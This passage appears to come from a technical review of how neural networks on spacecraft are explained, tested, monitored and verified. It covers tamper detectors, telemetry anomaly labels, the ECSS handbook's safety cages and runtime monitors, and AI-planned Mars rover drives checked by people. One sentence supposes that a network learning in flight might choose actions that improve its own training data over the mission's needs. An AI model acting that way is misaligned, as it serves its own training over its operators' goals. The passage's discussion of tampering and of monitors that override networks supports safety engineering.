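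It is less clear that the docking detector needed attributions at all. The published design shows only a set of weights between the 1,000 units and the nine outputs. If there is nothing else between them, each output is a weighted sum, and the attribution of output $k$ to unit $j$ is simply

$$\phi_{kj} = w_{kj}\,(h_j - \bar h_j) .$$

Here $h_j$ is the unit's activity for this picture, $\bar h_j$ is its average activity over the reference pictures, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight from the unit to the output. The weights and averages are fixed after training. All 9,000 attributions therefore come from the same 1,000 activities, and a detector could get the same information from them directly. The weights might still help by emphasising the units that most affect the estimate. Wang and colleagues do not compare their detector with one that uses the raw activities, so we can't tell from their results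 whether the attributions made it more accurate.

The formula also shows that these attributions explain only the network's last step, which they describe exactly because it is a weighted sum. They can show that one unit added two metres to the estimated distance, for example, but not what in the picture activated that unit. Tampering acts on the earlier layers, so an operator could not use the attributions to find the altered part of the picture. Quadir greatly overstates the method's reach in writing that it reveals what the AI has been "thinking".

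The detector is itself an opaque network, with about 457,000 weights judging by its layer sizes, so its alarms need explaining too. A mission would have to rely on tests to accept it, and the present tests cover only one technique for altering pictures, at the same five strengths used in training. They don't cover an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it.

The project did not work out what a spacecraft should do after an alarm. At 60 metres it could probably stop and back away, but at a few metres it may not have time. Wang told Quadir that the main aim is to reduce the harm from tampering, and that the team is now trying to make the networks more resistant. A runtime monitor that compared the estimated distance with a laser rangefinder's reading could catch a bad estimate whatever its cause. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), by another ESA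 team, calculates guaranteed bounds on the paths a spacecraft can take under a network's control, which doesn't require explaining the network's decisions.

### A network that learns normal telemetry

When a motor speeds up a reaction wheel, the spacecraft turns the other way. Conventional FDIR software compares each wheel measurement with fixed limits. *Convolutional neural network design and evaluation for real-time multivariate time series* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) describes such thresholds as "reliable, yet limited". A wheel's current and temperature might each stay within limits while the relationship between them becomes abnormal.

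Ciancarelli, Corallo and colleagues had already applied machine learning to such telemetry in *New Concepts Of Automated Anomaly Detection In Space Operations Through ML-Based Techniques* (2022), which involved the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space and the University of Bologna. Manovi's doctoral thesis at Bologna, *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing* (2026), describes a real anomaly that single-channel limits failed to detect in time. Monitoring several channels together revealed it earlier.

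Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues from Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA then tried to explain the alarms of such a monitor in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026). They used telemetry from an ESA Earth observation mission with four reaction wheels. Each wheel supplied four channels of measurements such as motor performance, rotation and temperature. The monitor takes 16 successive readings from each of the 16 channels, so each window contains 256 numbers.

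The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has about two million parameters, and the team trained it on about 850,000 windows of normal telemetry. The anomaly score is based on $\|X - \hat X\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between a window $X$ and the network's reproduction $\hat X$. A window unlike the training data should be harder to reproduce and so get a higher score.

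Most autoencoders pass the data through a middle layer much smaller than the input, so that they can't simply copy it. The middle layer here has 256 units, as many as there are numbers in the window. A layer that size doesn't prevent the network from reproducing faults as well as normal data, so tests are needed to show that it doesn't.

Real faults are rare, so the team made five synthetic kinds by altering normal telemetry:

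| Fault | Change to the 16 readings of a channel |
|---|---|
| Noise | Add a random amount to each reading |
| Offset | Raise or lower every reading by the same amount |
| Impulse | Add one spike, upwards or downwards |
| Spectral alteration | Treat the readings as one vector and rotate it |
| Step | Raise or lower only the first eight or the last eight readings |

Detection was measured by the probability that a faulty window gets a higher score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a fault affected all 16 channels, this probability rounded to 1 for every kind of fault. When a fault affected only one wheel, it was 0.97 for offsets and 1 for the other kinds.

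These results are less impressive than they look because the disturbances were large. The team gave each one as much energy as the normal signal and calls this a challenging test, but many real faults start much smaller. None of the five disturbances is a slow drift, although the team cites slow degradation as a reason to replace fixed limits.

The detection scores also don't measure how many faults the monitor catches at its actual alarm threshold. The team set that threshold so that fewer than one in 1,000 normal windows would exceed it, which still allows up to about 120 false alarms in a test set of 120,000 windows.

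### How a peephole produces a label

After an alarm, a separate calculation converts the activity at one layer of the autoencoder into a short list of scores called a peephole. Each score shows how strongly the activity resembles one kind of fault. Manovi, Capelli and colleagues had tried an earlier form of the method on networks that classify images, in *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers* (2024).

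The first step reduces the amount of data. The chosen layer turns its input $x$ into an output $y$ by multiplying by weights $W$ and adding offsets $b$. Both operations fit into one matrix $A$:

$$y = A\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = [\,W \mid b\,] .$$

Singular value decomposition factors this matrix as

$$A = P\,\Sigma\,Q^{\top} .$$

The columns of $Q$ are directions in the layer's input, and the numbers on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ show how much the layer amplifies each one. For instance, if a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 0.1, the first direction is just the first input. The team keeps the $\kappa = 50$ most amplified directions as a matrix $Q'$ and measures the input along them:

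$$v = Q'^{\top}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

This gives 50 numbers for each window. The method chooses the directions using only the layer's weights, not how faults change the activity. It would therefore discard a direction that the layer hardly amplifies, even if that direction separated two kinds of fault well.

The second step is clustering. A Gaussian mixture model describes where the vectors $v$ usually lie, using $C = 50$ overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a centre $\mu_i$, a matrix $K_i$ that describes its spread, and a weight $\phi_i$ that reflects how common it is. The model calculates how well a window fits each cluster and then scales the results so that they add up to one:

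$$\gamma_i(v) = \frac{\phi_i}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^{\kappa}\det K_i}}\;e^{-\frac12 (v-\mu_i)^{\top}K_i^{-1}(v-\mu_i)}, \qquad d_i = \frac{\gamma_i(v)}{\sum_j \gamma_j(v)} .$$

The third step connects the clusters to labels that people understand. The team runs windows with known faults through the network and counts how many windows with fault $i$ fall in cluster $j$. Dividing this count, $u_{ij}$, by the total for the cluster gives a table $U$, from which the peephole $p$ follows:

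$$U_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_k u_{kj}}, \qquad p = U d .$$

Suppose there are only two clusters. In the first, 90% of the known faults are offsets and 10% are noise. In the second, 25% are offsets and 75% are noise. If a new window belongs 80% to the first cluster and 20% to the second, its score for an offset is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.77$, and its score for noise is 0.23.

Capelli and colleagues avoided a second neural network for labelling the faults because it would be opaque and might need too much computing. But a model with 50 clusters in 50 dimensions isn't readable either. Its centres, spreads and weights, together with the table $U$, contain more than 66,000 fitted numbers. An engineer can follow each step of the calculation but would learn little from the numbers.

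The team says that peepholes need only a "marginal" increase in computing, but gives no measurement. A rough estimate supports this. Measuring the 50 directions takes fewer than 400,000 multiplications, about a fifth as many as the layer itself, and comparing the result with the clusters takes about 125,000 more. Both steps together would take about five milliseconds at the speed that Kothari and colleagues estimate for a 100 MHz space processor, and they run only after an alarm. Manovi reports that autoencoders for this kind of monitoring, though not the peepholes, have run fast enough on the GR740, a radiation-tolerant processor used in many European missions.

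### Which fault and which wheel

When a fault affected every channel, the peepholes separated the five kinds of fault fairly well, but partly confused spectral alteration with noise and steps. They did less well when the fault affected one wheel, arguably the more realistic case, and tended to confuse spectral alteration with noise, and offsets with steps. Confusing an offset with a step may not matter much, since a step is an offset that starts or ends within the window.

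The team also built peepholes with the four wheels as labels, to identify the faulty wheel. These identified it correctly for noise and impulses, but strongly favoured the first wheel for the other three kinds of fault. A spacecraft with four wheels can usually manage with three, so FDIR software that acted on a wrong label might switch off a healthy wheel and leave the faulty one running. Manovi describes the ability to locate faults as "weak but actionable", which seems too optimistic for offsets and steps.

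Capelli and colleagues interpret the result as a bias in the autoencoder, and they say that finding such biases is a benefit of the method. They may be right, but the bias could also come from the labelling. The 50 directions might carry more information about the first wheel than about the others, or the clusters might fit its faults better. Repeating the analysis with other directions and clusters, and with a retrained autoencoder, would help distinguish these explanations.

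The test data also contained a real anomaly that experts had identified. Its peepholes pointed to an offset or a step, and the telemetry showed a change of about that shape. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and an engineer could have seen the same thing in the telemetry. The label would be more useful on a spacecraft that can't send all its telemetry to the ground, since five scores take up much less room than 256 readings. *Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Phillips, 2026) also addresses explainable alerts for missions with limited downlinks, specifically for thermal faults.

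### Unfamiliar faults

People choose the labels before launch, but a learned monitor is most valuable when it detects a fault that nobody expected. The peephole has no label for "none of these". The numbers in $d$ add up to one, as do those in each column of $U$, so the scores in $p$ also add up to one. A sixth kind of fault will therefore always look like one of the five or a mixture of them.

The scores can even look most certain when the window is least familiar. With two equally common clusters on a line, centred at 0 and 10 and each with a standard deviation of 1, a window at 5 belongs equally to both. A window at 100 is 90 standard deviations from the nearer cluster, yet the formula assigns it almost entirely to that cluster because the other is even further away. Both values of $\gamma_i$ are practically zero at 100, which would show that the window is unfamiliar, but dividing by their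 sum removes that information.

Manovi proposes giving the monitor a confidence score as well as an anomaly score. Each combination of the two calls for a different response:

| Anomaly score | Confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Continue as normal |
| High | High | Raise the alarm, and possibly start recovery on board |
| Low | Low | Continue, but record more data and perhaps issue a warning |
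| High | Low | Record and diagnose, delay drastic action and involve the ground |

This is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar faults, because the spacecraft would still react to them without relying on a doubtful label. But the simplest confidence score in the thesis, the share of normal windows with a higher anomaly score than the current one, does not fit the table. If only one in 1,000 normal windows exceeds the alarm threshold, every window above that threshold has a confidence below 0.001. No alarm would count as confident unless engineers set the confidence threshold almost at zero.

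A confidence score based on how far the network's activity is from its normal range has a similar problem, because a real fault increases that distance. Engineers could instead measure the distance from both normal windows and known faults. A familiar fault would then get high confidence and an unfamiliar one low confidence, as required in the table.

The Bologna group has also combined the activity of several layers into one confidence score, described in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025). Manovi tested a score of this kind on image classifiers and found that it could help detect unfamiliar and tampered pictures, though other methods did better in some tests. The score uses no attributions, which makes it more plausible that City's docking detector could have worked without them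 too.

### What the label explains

A label such as "offset" describes the shape of a signal. It can narrow an engineer's search for the cause, but the method was not trained on physical causes, so the engineer still has to find out whether the wheel's bearing is wearing out, its motor is failing or a sensor has shifted.

The label also doesn't explain why the network raised the alarm. The alarm depends on the difference between the input and the final output. The peephole is calculated separately from one layer, and the autoencoder never uses it. If someone swapped the rows for "offset" and "noise" in the table $U$, the labels would change accordingly, but the monitor would raise the same alarms.

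The peephole uses the network's real activity, so it contains some information about the computation. Engineers could test how much by changing the activity along the 50 directions and measuring the effect on the anomaly score, much as Lundstrom and colleagues switched off neurons in the Mars network. If the score hardly changed, the activity shown in the peephole would matter little to the alarm. Capelli and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

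For finding the faulty wheel, there is also a simpler method. The anomaly score is built from a sum over the 16 channels:

$$\|X - \hat X\|_F^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{16}\|w_c - \hat w_c\|^2 ,$$

where $w_c$ contains the readings of channel $c$ and $\hat w_c$ is the network's reproduction of them. Software could add up the four terms for each wheel and report the wheel with the largest total. This division needs no reference input, clusters or labels, and it works for unfamiliar faults as well as familiar ones. It can still mislead, because a fault in one channel may spoil the reproduction of another. Capelli and colleagues do not compare their peepholes with it, although the comparison would have helped to show whether the bias towards the first wheel lies in the autoencoder or in the labelling.

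## The European machine learning handbook for space

Before flying City's docking detector or Bologna's wheel monitor, a European mission would have to decide what evidence to ask for. The usual rules come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which ESA, national space agencies and industry associations develop common standards. Its advice on learned software is in the *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A), first issued on 15 November 2024. Airbus convened the working group that wrote it, according to ESA's presentation *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*. The other members came from ESA, the French and German space agencies, ArianeGroup, Spacebel and MathWorks.

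### Guidance, not requirements

ECSS puts its requirements in standards, and its handbooks only offer guidance on meeting them. Each project decides how far a standard applies to it, a step called tailoring. The general software standard, which ECSS revised in April 2025, covers all software in a space system, including neural networks. The working group advises projects to follow the standards as far as they can and to drop only the activities that are impossible for a learned component. For example, inspecting the code of a complex network makes no sense.

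The working group also admits that the existing requirements are not enough to verify machine learning for critical uses, because ECSS wrote them for deterministic control algorithms. ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* notes that engineers develop a network by training, evaluating and optimising it repeatedly, which doesn't fit the development process behind the ECSS standards. It calls for separate evidence about the data, the trained model and the version that engineers install on the spacecraft.

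Requirements may follow, as a 2025 ECSS chart lists a standard on machine learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, apparently as a new document. ESA has also run a project that tried out verification methods on telemetry monitoring, visual navigation and Earth observation, partly to help extend the handbook.

### How criticality sets the evidence

ECSS puts software into four categories, from A (the most critical) to D. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether anything else could compensate for it:

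| Worst effect of a failure | Nothing compensates | Something compensates |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | – |

Hardware, an operating procedure or other software can compensate. Compensating software takes the category that the network would have had without it.

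A network belongs in category B if its failure could lose the mission and nothing would compensate for that failure. If engineers add a small program that prevents the loss, the network drops to category C and the program is placed in category B. The stricter requirements of category B then apply to code that people can read and analyse, so a mission can use a network that nobody can fully explain.

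The handbook does not cover category A, so it excludes any network whose failure could kill someone, unless an independent safeguard can prevent the death. This safeguard moves the network to category B, but any software that provides the safeguard must meet category A requirements.

ECSS adds few demands of its own for each category. For B and C, it advises engineers to consider whether the program that runs the network needs qualification. For B, it also recommends that the network and its safeguards share as little power, memory and data hardware as possible. The other differences between categories come from the general standards.

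The handbook also gives a rule of thumb for classifiers, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

For a classifier that detects hazards, $P$ is the share of its alarms that are correct and $R$ is the share of real hazards that it finds. The working group suggests aiming for a score above 0.9 and rejecting anything below 0.8. A network with $P = R = 0.9$ scores 0.9 but misses one hazard in ten. That might be acceptable for finding ships, but not for a lander avoiding boulders. The working group says the acceptable level depends on the application, so 0.9 is not a general pass mark.

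### Aviation and NASA

ECSS took many of its definitions from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), including a scale of autonomy with three levels. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system works with one, and a level 3 system acts more independently. The EASA guidance that the handbook cites is for level 1, where a pilot can question the system's advice. That guidance suits a network that helps diagnose faults in a control room better than one that commands thrusters near Jupiter.

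Aviation also uses numerical targets. The handbook quotes an example from DEEL, a research project on certifying machine learning, in which the probability of a catastrophic event must be below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting that claim with tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers in both aviation and space therefore have to combine tests with analysis and independent backups.

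The working group expected space projects to reuse much of a machine learning standard that European and American aviation bodies were preparing together. That work led to ED-324, which was applied to the helicopter weight estimator.

NASA's general software rules put software for crewed spacecraft in Class A and most software that flies uncrewed ones in Class B. These classes depend mainly on the software's purpose, while the ECSS categories also depend on what could compensate for a failure. ECSS reported in 2024 that neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished standards for engineering and qualifying AI. Each project had to define its own, so two missions could require quite different evidence about the same network.

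### Data and tests

Engineers should begin by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they intend the component to work. For a docking camera, this might include the distance to the target, the angle of the Sun and the brightness of the background. Engineers can then check whether the data cover this range, including its extremes, and test the network separately on the hardest conditions, such as low light.

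The working group recommends dividing the data into a training set, a set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set that engineers use only once. It suggests keeping about 10% of the data for the test set if there are fewer than 10,000 examples, and about 1% if there are more than a million. If the network makes no errors on the test set, the $3/n$ rule gives the error rate that this result supports, assuming that the examples are independent and represent the conditions in flight.

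These assumptions fail if information from the test set leaks into training, which ECSS warns can easily happen with sequential data. The warning seems to apply to City's docking pictures, because successive pictures from one approach are almost identical. The team could have set a harder test by holding out whole approaches.

Missions rarely have real data before launch, so they use simulated images and laboratory measurements. The working group accepts this practice but notes that the difference between a good simulator and reality is hard to quantify.

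ECSS calls a network locally robust if it responds in the same way to similar inputs, and globally robust if it still does its job when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Engineers can test for both by adding the noise they expect from an ageing sensor, feeding the network inputs from outside its domain, or altering inputs to mislead it. They can also flip bits in the weights to imitate radiation damage.

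Engineers often compress a network to fit it on a flight computer. The compressed version may behave differently, so they should repeat the tests on it. They should also measure its speed and power use on the flight hardware, including peak power, because an average can hide short current spikes like those on Lupu and colleagues' satellite.

Some of the suggested tests are based on ordinary software practice. Just as software testers count how many of a program's branches their tests have run, they can count how many of a network's units their tests have activated. This is a weak measure because a single input could activate every unit, giving full coverage after testing only one of the many possible combinations of activations.

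Subset simulation is more promising for rare failures. Engineers divide the failure into stages that lead towards it and estimate the probability of reaching each stage from the one before:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_m \mid S_{m-1}) .$$

For a collision, $S_1$ might mean passing within 10 metres of the target, $S_2$ within 5 metres, and the last stage $S_m$ hitting it. If there are six stages and each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous stage is reached, the probability of a collision is one in a million. Engineers could estimate this with thousands of runs instead of millions. The method can miss a failure that comes without warning, such as a sudden wrong output for one unusual picture.

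Testing continues after launch because sensors wear out and thrusters fail. The working group recommends recording how the inputs shift, how many outputs are invalid and how close the outputs come to the safety limits. It also advises engineers to retrain the network on the ground instead of letting it keep learning in flight. A network that learned on board might select actions that improve its own training data over those that serve the mission.

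### Are explanations required?

ECSS does not require explanations, but the working group advises engineers choosing a model to favour explainability "when possible", since it helps them understand errors. The group accepts that some applications don't benefit from explainability and can put performance first.

The handbook only gives guidance, so it doesn't require models to explain their predictions, even though one sentence says that for certain tasks the model "must also explain how it came to the prediction". That sentence comes from a passage about why people want explanations in high-risk settings. ECSS also sets no test that an explanation must pass, so a reviewer who wanted to enforce the sentence would have no standard to apply.

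The working group treats explanations as one kind of evidence. It lists explainability as one of five qualities of a model, alongside functionality, reliability, robustness and resilience, which is the ability to keep operating after a fault. It suggests using saliency maps to find inputs that cause unexpected behaviour, and warns that every explanation method gives only a partial understanding. But it does not explain how to check that an attribution is faithful, for instance by testing it with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Its advice to start with the simplest model that meets the need is safer, and close to Rudin's position.

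Other European researchers have given explanations a larger role. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues argued in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (2023) that a network in a critical system must work with modern FDIR, which in their view requires "significant explainability". Whether it does depends on the FDIR software's task. The software only has to recognise the danger to stop a dangerous command, but it needs some account of why the network gave that command to work out whether the network, a sensor or a thruster caused the problem.

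### Failure analysis and the safety cage

ECSS recommends failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) as a minimum. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, then trace the effects on that part and on the whole spacecraft. A learned component might fail to act, act wrongly or act at the wrong time. It might also receive too much or too little data, or produce a value that is incorrect, out of range or of the wrong type. Engineers can do this analysis without knowing how the network works, because they only need to trace the effects of a wrong output.

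They then choose a response to each serious failure. The working group suggests asking what could stop the failure from spreading, what rules and measurements this would need, and which option would restrict the network least.

The handbook's main example is a lunar lander whose network estimates the height above the surface and so determines when the engines fire. Firing too early wastes fuel, which the mission can probably tolerate, but firing too late causes a crash. Engineers could add a second laser instrument, run a conventional height calculation alongside the network, or check whether the current inputs resemble the training data. A simple program would then decide which estimate to use, and could favour the conventional one as the lander neared the ground. This is sensible, but it reduces the network's influence when its greater accuracy would be most useful.

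ECSS uses the term "safety cage" for a kind of runtime monitor, a separate check that overrides a component when set limits are exceeded. Engineers use the failure analysis to identify catastrophic states, then mark out warning states from which the spacecraft can still recover. When the spacecraft enters a warning state, the cage either blocks a command or forces an action, such as backing away. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a cage of this kind on the small satellite InnoCube.

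For docking, ECSS suggests comparing the network's distance estimates with a range calculated by a Kalman filter, a conventional method that combines measurements with a model of the spacecraft's motion. If an estimate falls outside the range, the FDIR software can rely on other sensors or steer the spacecraft away.

The working group also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". City's docking detector breaks this rule because it uses one network to protect another. Both were trained on similar images, so an unfamiliar view could cause both to fail at once. A mission could still use the detector as an extra warning, but under this rule not as its main protection.

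The idea of checking a system's commands against a separate set of rules is older than deep networks. ECSS cites a railway signalling system described in 1991, in which such rules checked every command, and a 2003 study of the same approach for autonomous spacecraft. Remote Agent flew under a similar arrangement, in which the conventional fault protection could shut it down.

### What a runtime monitor can guarantee

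Suppose a spacecraft approaches another at speed $v$, and its thrusters can speed it up or slow it down at a rate $a$. The monitor needs a time $\tau$ to notice a problem and take over, including the wait for its next check. In the worst case, the network spends this time accelerating towards the target. The distance needed to stop is then

$$D = v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2a} .$$

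The first two terms give the distance covered before the monitor takes over, and the last gives the braking distance. $D$ is 2.84 metres if $v$ is 0.2 metres per second, $a$ is 0.01 metres per second squared and $\tau$ is 2 seconds. If the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the monitor must take over when the measured distance falls to 3.34 metres.

This rule prevents a collision whatever the network computes. At every check, either the spacecraft has enough room to stop after another delay, or the monitor takes control. Nobody needs to know why the network wanted to accelerate. But the guarantee depends on three conditions:

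- The danger must be measurable. Distance and speed are easy to measure. Whether the ground below a lander is safe is much harder, and measuring it may require another network.
- The warning must come early enough. At 2 metres per second, the same spacecraft would need 208 metres to stop.
- There must be a safe condition to fall back to. InnoCube can switch its controller off and tumble safely for a while, but a lander can't stop in mid-air and wait for instructions.

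Switching to the safe condition can also be dangerous. The working group warns that a backup may take the spacecraft through other unsafe states on the way, so engineers need to check the whole transition.

A monitor protects only against dangers that somebody has listed, so one that checks only thruster commands won't detect a failing power supply. It also can't make the mission succeed. If the network triggers the monitor on every approach, the spacecraft will stay safe but never dock. ECSS suggests penalising the network during training when it comes close to the limits, which should make interruptions rarer.

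### Proving limits on a network's output

Formal verification can sometimes show before launch that a network will never exceed a limit. The simplest method replaces each input with an interval and calculates the interval that contains every possible output. Take a network with one unit:

$$y = \max(0,\; 2a - b), \qquad 0.4 \le a \le 0.6, \qquad 0.1 \le b \le 0.3 .$$

The term $2a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting the largest $b$ from the smallest $2a$ gives 0.5, and subtracting the smallest $b$ from the largest $2a$ gives 1.1. Both are positive, so $y$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1 and can't exceed a limit of 1.5. The calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no set of tests can do.

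For a whole layer with weights $W$, offsets $c$ and inputs between $l$ and $u$, the bounds before the nonlinear step are

$$\text{lower} = W^+ l + W^- u + c, \qquad \text{upper} = W^+ u + W^- l + c ,$$

where $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. Applying $\max(0, \cdot)$ to both gives the intervals for the next layer. Each weight takes part in two multiplications, so even the largest controllers that Hobbs and colleagues describe need fewer than three million, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

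The interval method's bounds are always valid, but in deeper networks they can be too wide to be useful. Suppose two units both compute $\max(0, a)$ and the output is their difference, which is always zero. The method treats the two units as independent, so it gives bounds of $-0.2$ and $0.2$. Such errors usually build up from layer to layer.

Splitting the interval for $a$ in half and treating each half separately narrows the result to between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. But dividing each of a dozen inputs into ten parts gives a trillion cases, and a camera picture has far too many inputs for this method. Other methods replace each unit's response with a simpler shape and solve an optimisation problem, which gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

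ECSS warns that formal verification can take more computing than training did, and that it becomes difficult even for quite shallow networks. It advises engineers to combine proofs with sampling. The true maximum output then lies between the highest value seen in test runs and the upper limit established by the proof.

Engineers can prove that a classifier's label for one picture will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Such a proof would help against tampering, but it doesn't show that the label is correct or that the network will label the next picture correctly.

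Every proof also depends on the input range. In the example, a faulty sensor that returned $a = 0.9$ could raise $y$ to 1.7, above the limit. A runtime monitor could catch this by checking that $a$ stays between 0.4 and 0.6. ECSS treats proofs and safety cages mainly as alternatives, and expects better methods to let some networks fly without a cage. That seems too optimistic for a network that reads real sensors, because something still has to check that its inputs stay within the range assumed in the proof.

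### Proofs for spacecraft guidance

Limiting each command does not limit the spacecraft's path, because each command affects the network's next input. Izzo and colleagues describe networks that imitate the best trajectories calculated on the ground. If engineers train such a network on too few examples, the spacecraft can drift into situations that training never covered, and the control can become unstable even if every command stays within its limits.

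In 2023, Izzo and colleagues reported successes with these networks in simulated landings, interplanetary transfers and close approaches. They also reported flights on small drones, where a network with three hidden layers of 120 units produced 450 commands a second. They still considered qualifying and validating such a network for a critical system an unresolved challenge.

The ESA project on verifying neural controllers analyses the spacecraft's path directly. The team puts the network inside the equations of motion and expresses the result, such as the closest distance to another spacecraft, as a polynomial in the starting position and speed. Because the polynomial keeps track of quantities that depend on the same starting point, they can cancel, unlike the two units in the interval example. Where one polynomial is not accurate enough, the software splits the region of starting points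 and uses several. It then adds an upper estimate of the remaining error to give a guaranteed bound on the result.

The team has applied this to a network that controls one spacecraft's motion relative to another, and can mark regions where every path stays within the mission's tolerances. Random simulations can't do this because they test only some of the possible starting points. ESA does not report how large a region the method can cover or how long the calculation takes. The bound also holds only for the equations the team used, so a thruster that responds late could still take the spacecraft outside the bound.

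## Mars rover drives planned by a generative model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars proposed by Claude, a generative model made by Anthropic. A generative model is a deep network that produces new text or code. Claude is far too large for the proofs that ESA applies to small guidance networks, but the mission could use its routes because people and conventional software checked them before the rover moved.

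### From orbital images to commands

A signal took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody could steer it directly. Human planners have worked around this delay on NASA's Mars rovers for 28 years by studying the terrain and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used high-resolution orbital images and slope data from elevation models to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then generated a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. The two drives together equalled about 1% of the distance it had driven on Mars by then. Neither was unusually long, since the rover had covered 411.7 metres in a single day that June.

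According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built each path from ten-metre segments, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier Mars mission.

The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", from the same images and data that those planners use. Anthropic reports that the planners made minor changes and had ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. These showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the planners split the route more precisely there. JPL's description therefore fits the route Claude proposed better than the one sent to Mars.

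Two successful drives are very weak evidence about Claude's reliability. Even if they were independent trials, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at the 95% confidence level, since $1 - \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78$. The drives also tested Claude together with its reviewers and the rover's software. Neither account compares Claude's routes with routes that people planned over the same ground.

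### The checks before and during the drive

After Claude proposed a route, the rover planners reviewed it, and the engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation, which the mission uses every day, was used to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. Predicting hazards is much harder than checking compatibility, because a valid command can still send the rover into soft sand. The number of variables indicates how much the simulation covered, but it does not measure how accurately the simulation represented the ground.

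The last check took place on Mars. Perseverance has a conventional navigation program, AutoNav, which builds a map of the terrain from pairs of camera images and picks a safe path towards the next waypoint. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, list the modes in which the rover had driven by 11 December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
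| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles it detects and around keep-out zones that planners have drawn | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Looks for obstacles in the same way, but stops if one is in its path | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 23.4% |

Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously. Steven Lee, who manages the project, gave the same 90% in The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 75.3% in the table, unless the two were calculated differently.

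On 10 December the rover chose at least some of its path itself. NASA published an orbital image that shows both the route through Claude's waypoints and the one the rover took. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows an animation of the drive made with Caspian, a tool that shows planners why the rover chose one path over others. The planners could therefore explain the decisions of the rover's conventional program, but neither JPL nor Anthropic mentions a way to explain Claude's.

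### Why nobody needed an attribution

A route is a list of places and commands written before the rover moves. To accept it, a reviewer has to know whether the rover can cross the ground safely, and the images and simulation provide the evidence for this. An attribution might show that a dark patch in an orbital image led Claude to route the rover left. The reviewer would still have to find out whether the patch was sand, and could do so without the attribution. If Claude chose a safe route for a bad reason, the rover would not be harmed on that drive.

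The mission already had a process for checking routes, because human planners make mistakes too. Claude ran on Earth, unlike AEGIS, which selects rocks on board, so the engineers had to handle proposals from a new source but no new flight software. In ECSS terms, an operating procedure compensated for the network's possible failures.

Changes to AutoNav went through a much slower process, although engineers could read every line of its code. AutoNav originally refused slopes above 16 degrees, and in spring 2024 it could not drive for two months, partly because of this limit. Engineers ran thousands of simulations before they loosened its driving limits (Verma, 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*). The new software reached the rover in August 2025, but the full-size test rover on Earth had lost some wheel motors to another test, so the project kept some new driving features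 switched off for months until engineers finished testing them. The project thus required more evidence for readable code that acted on board than for an opaque network whose output people could inspect first.

Perseverance uses a similar approach with a commercial processor that finds the rover's position by matching its photographs to an orbital map. At least 46 bits of the processor's memory have become unreliable. Engineers wrote software to avoid these bits, and the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In February 2026 the first run failed and the next two agreed, so the rover used the result. This works because memory errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong position twice. Running Claude twice and comparing the routes would be a weaker check, since both runs could make the same mistake about a patch of sand.

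### How a bad route could get through

Suppose the model proposes a dangerous route with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the chance that the reviewers miss the danger, $m_2$ the chance that the simulation then misses it too, and $m_3$ the chance that the rover's own checks also fail. The probability that a given drive ends badly is

$$P = p\,m_1\,m_2\,m_3 .$$

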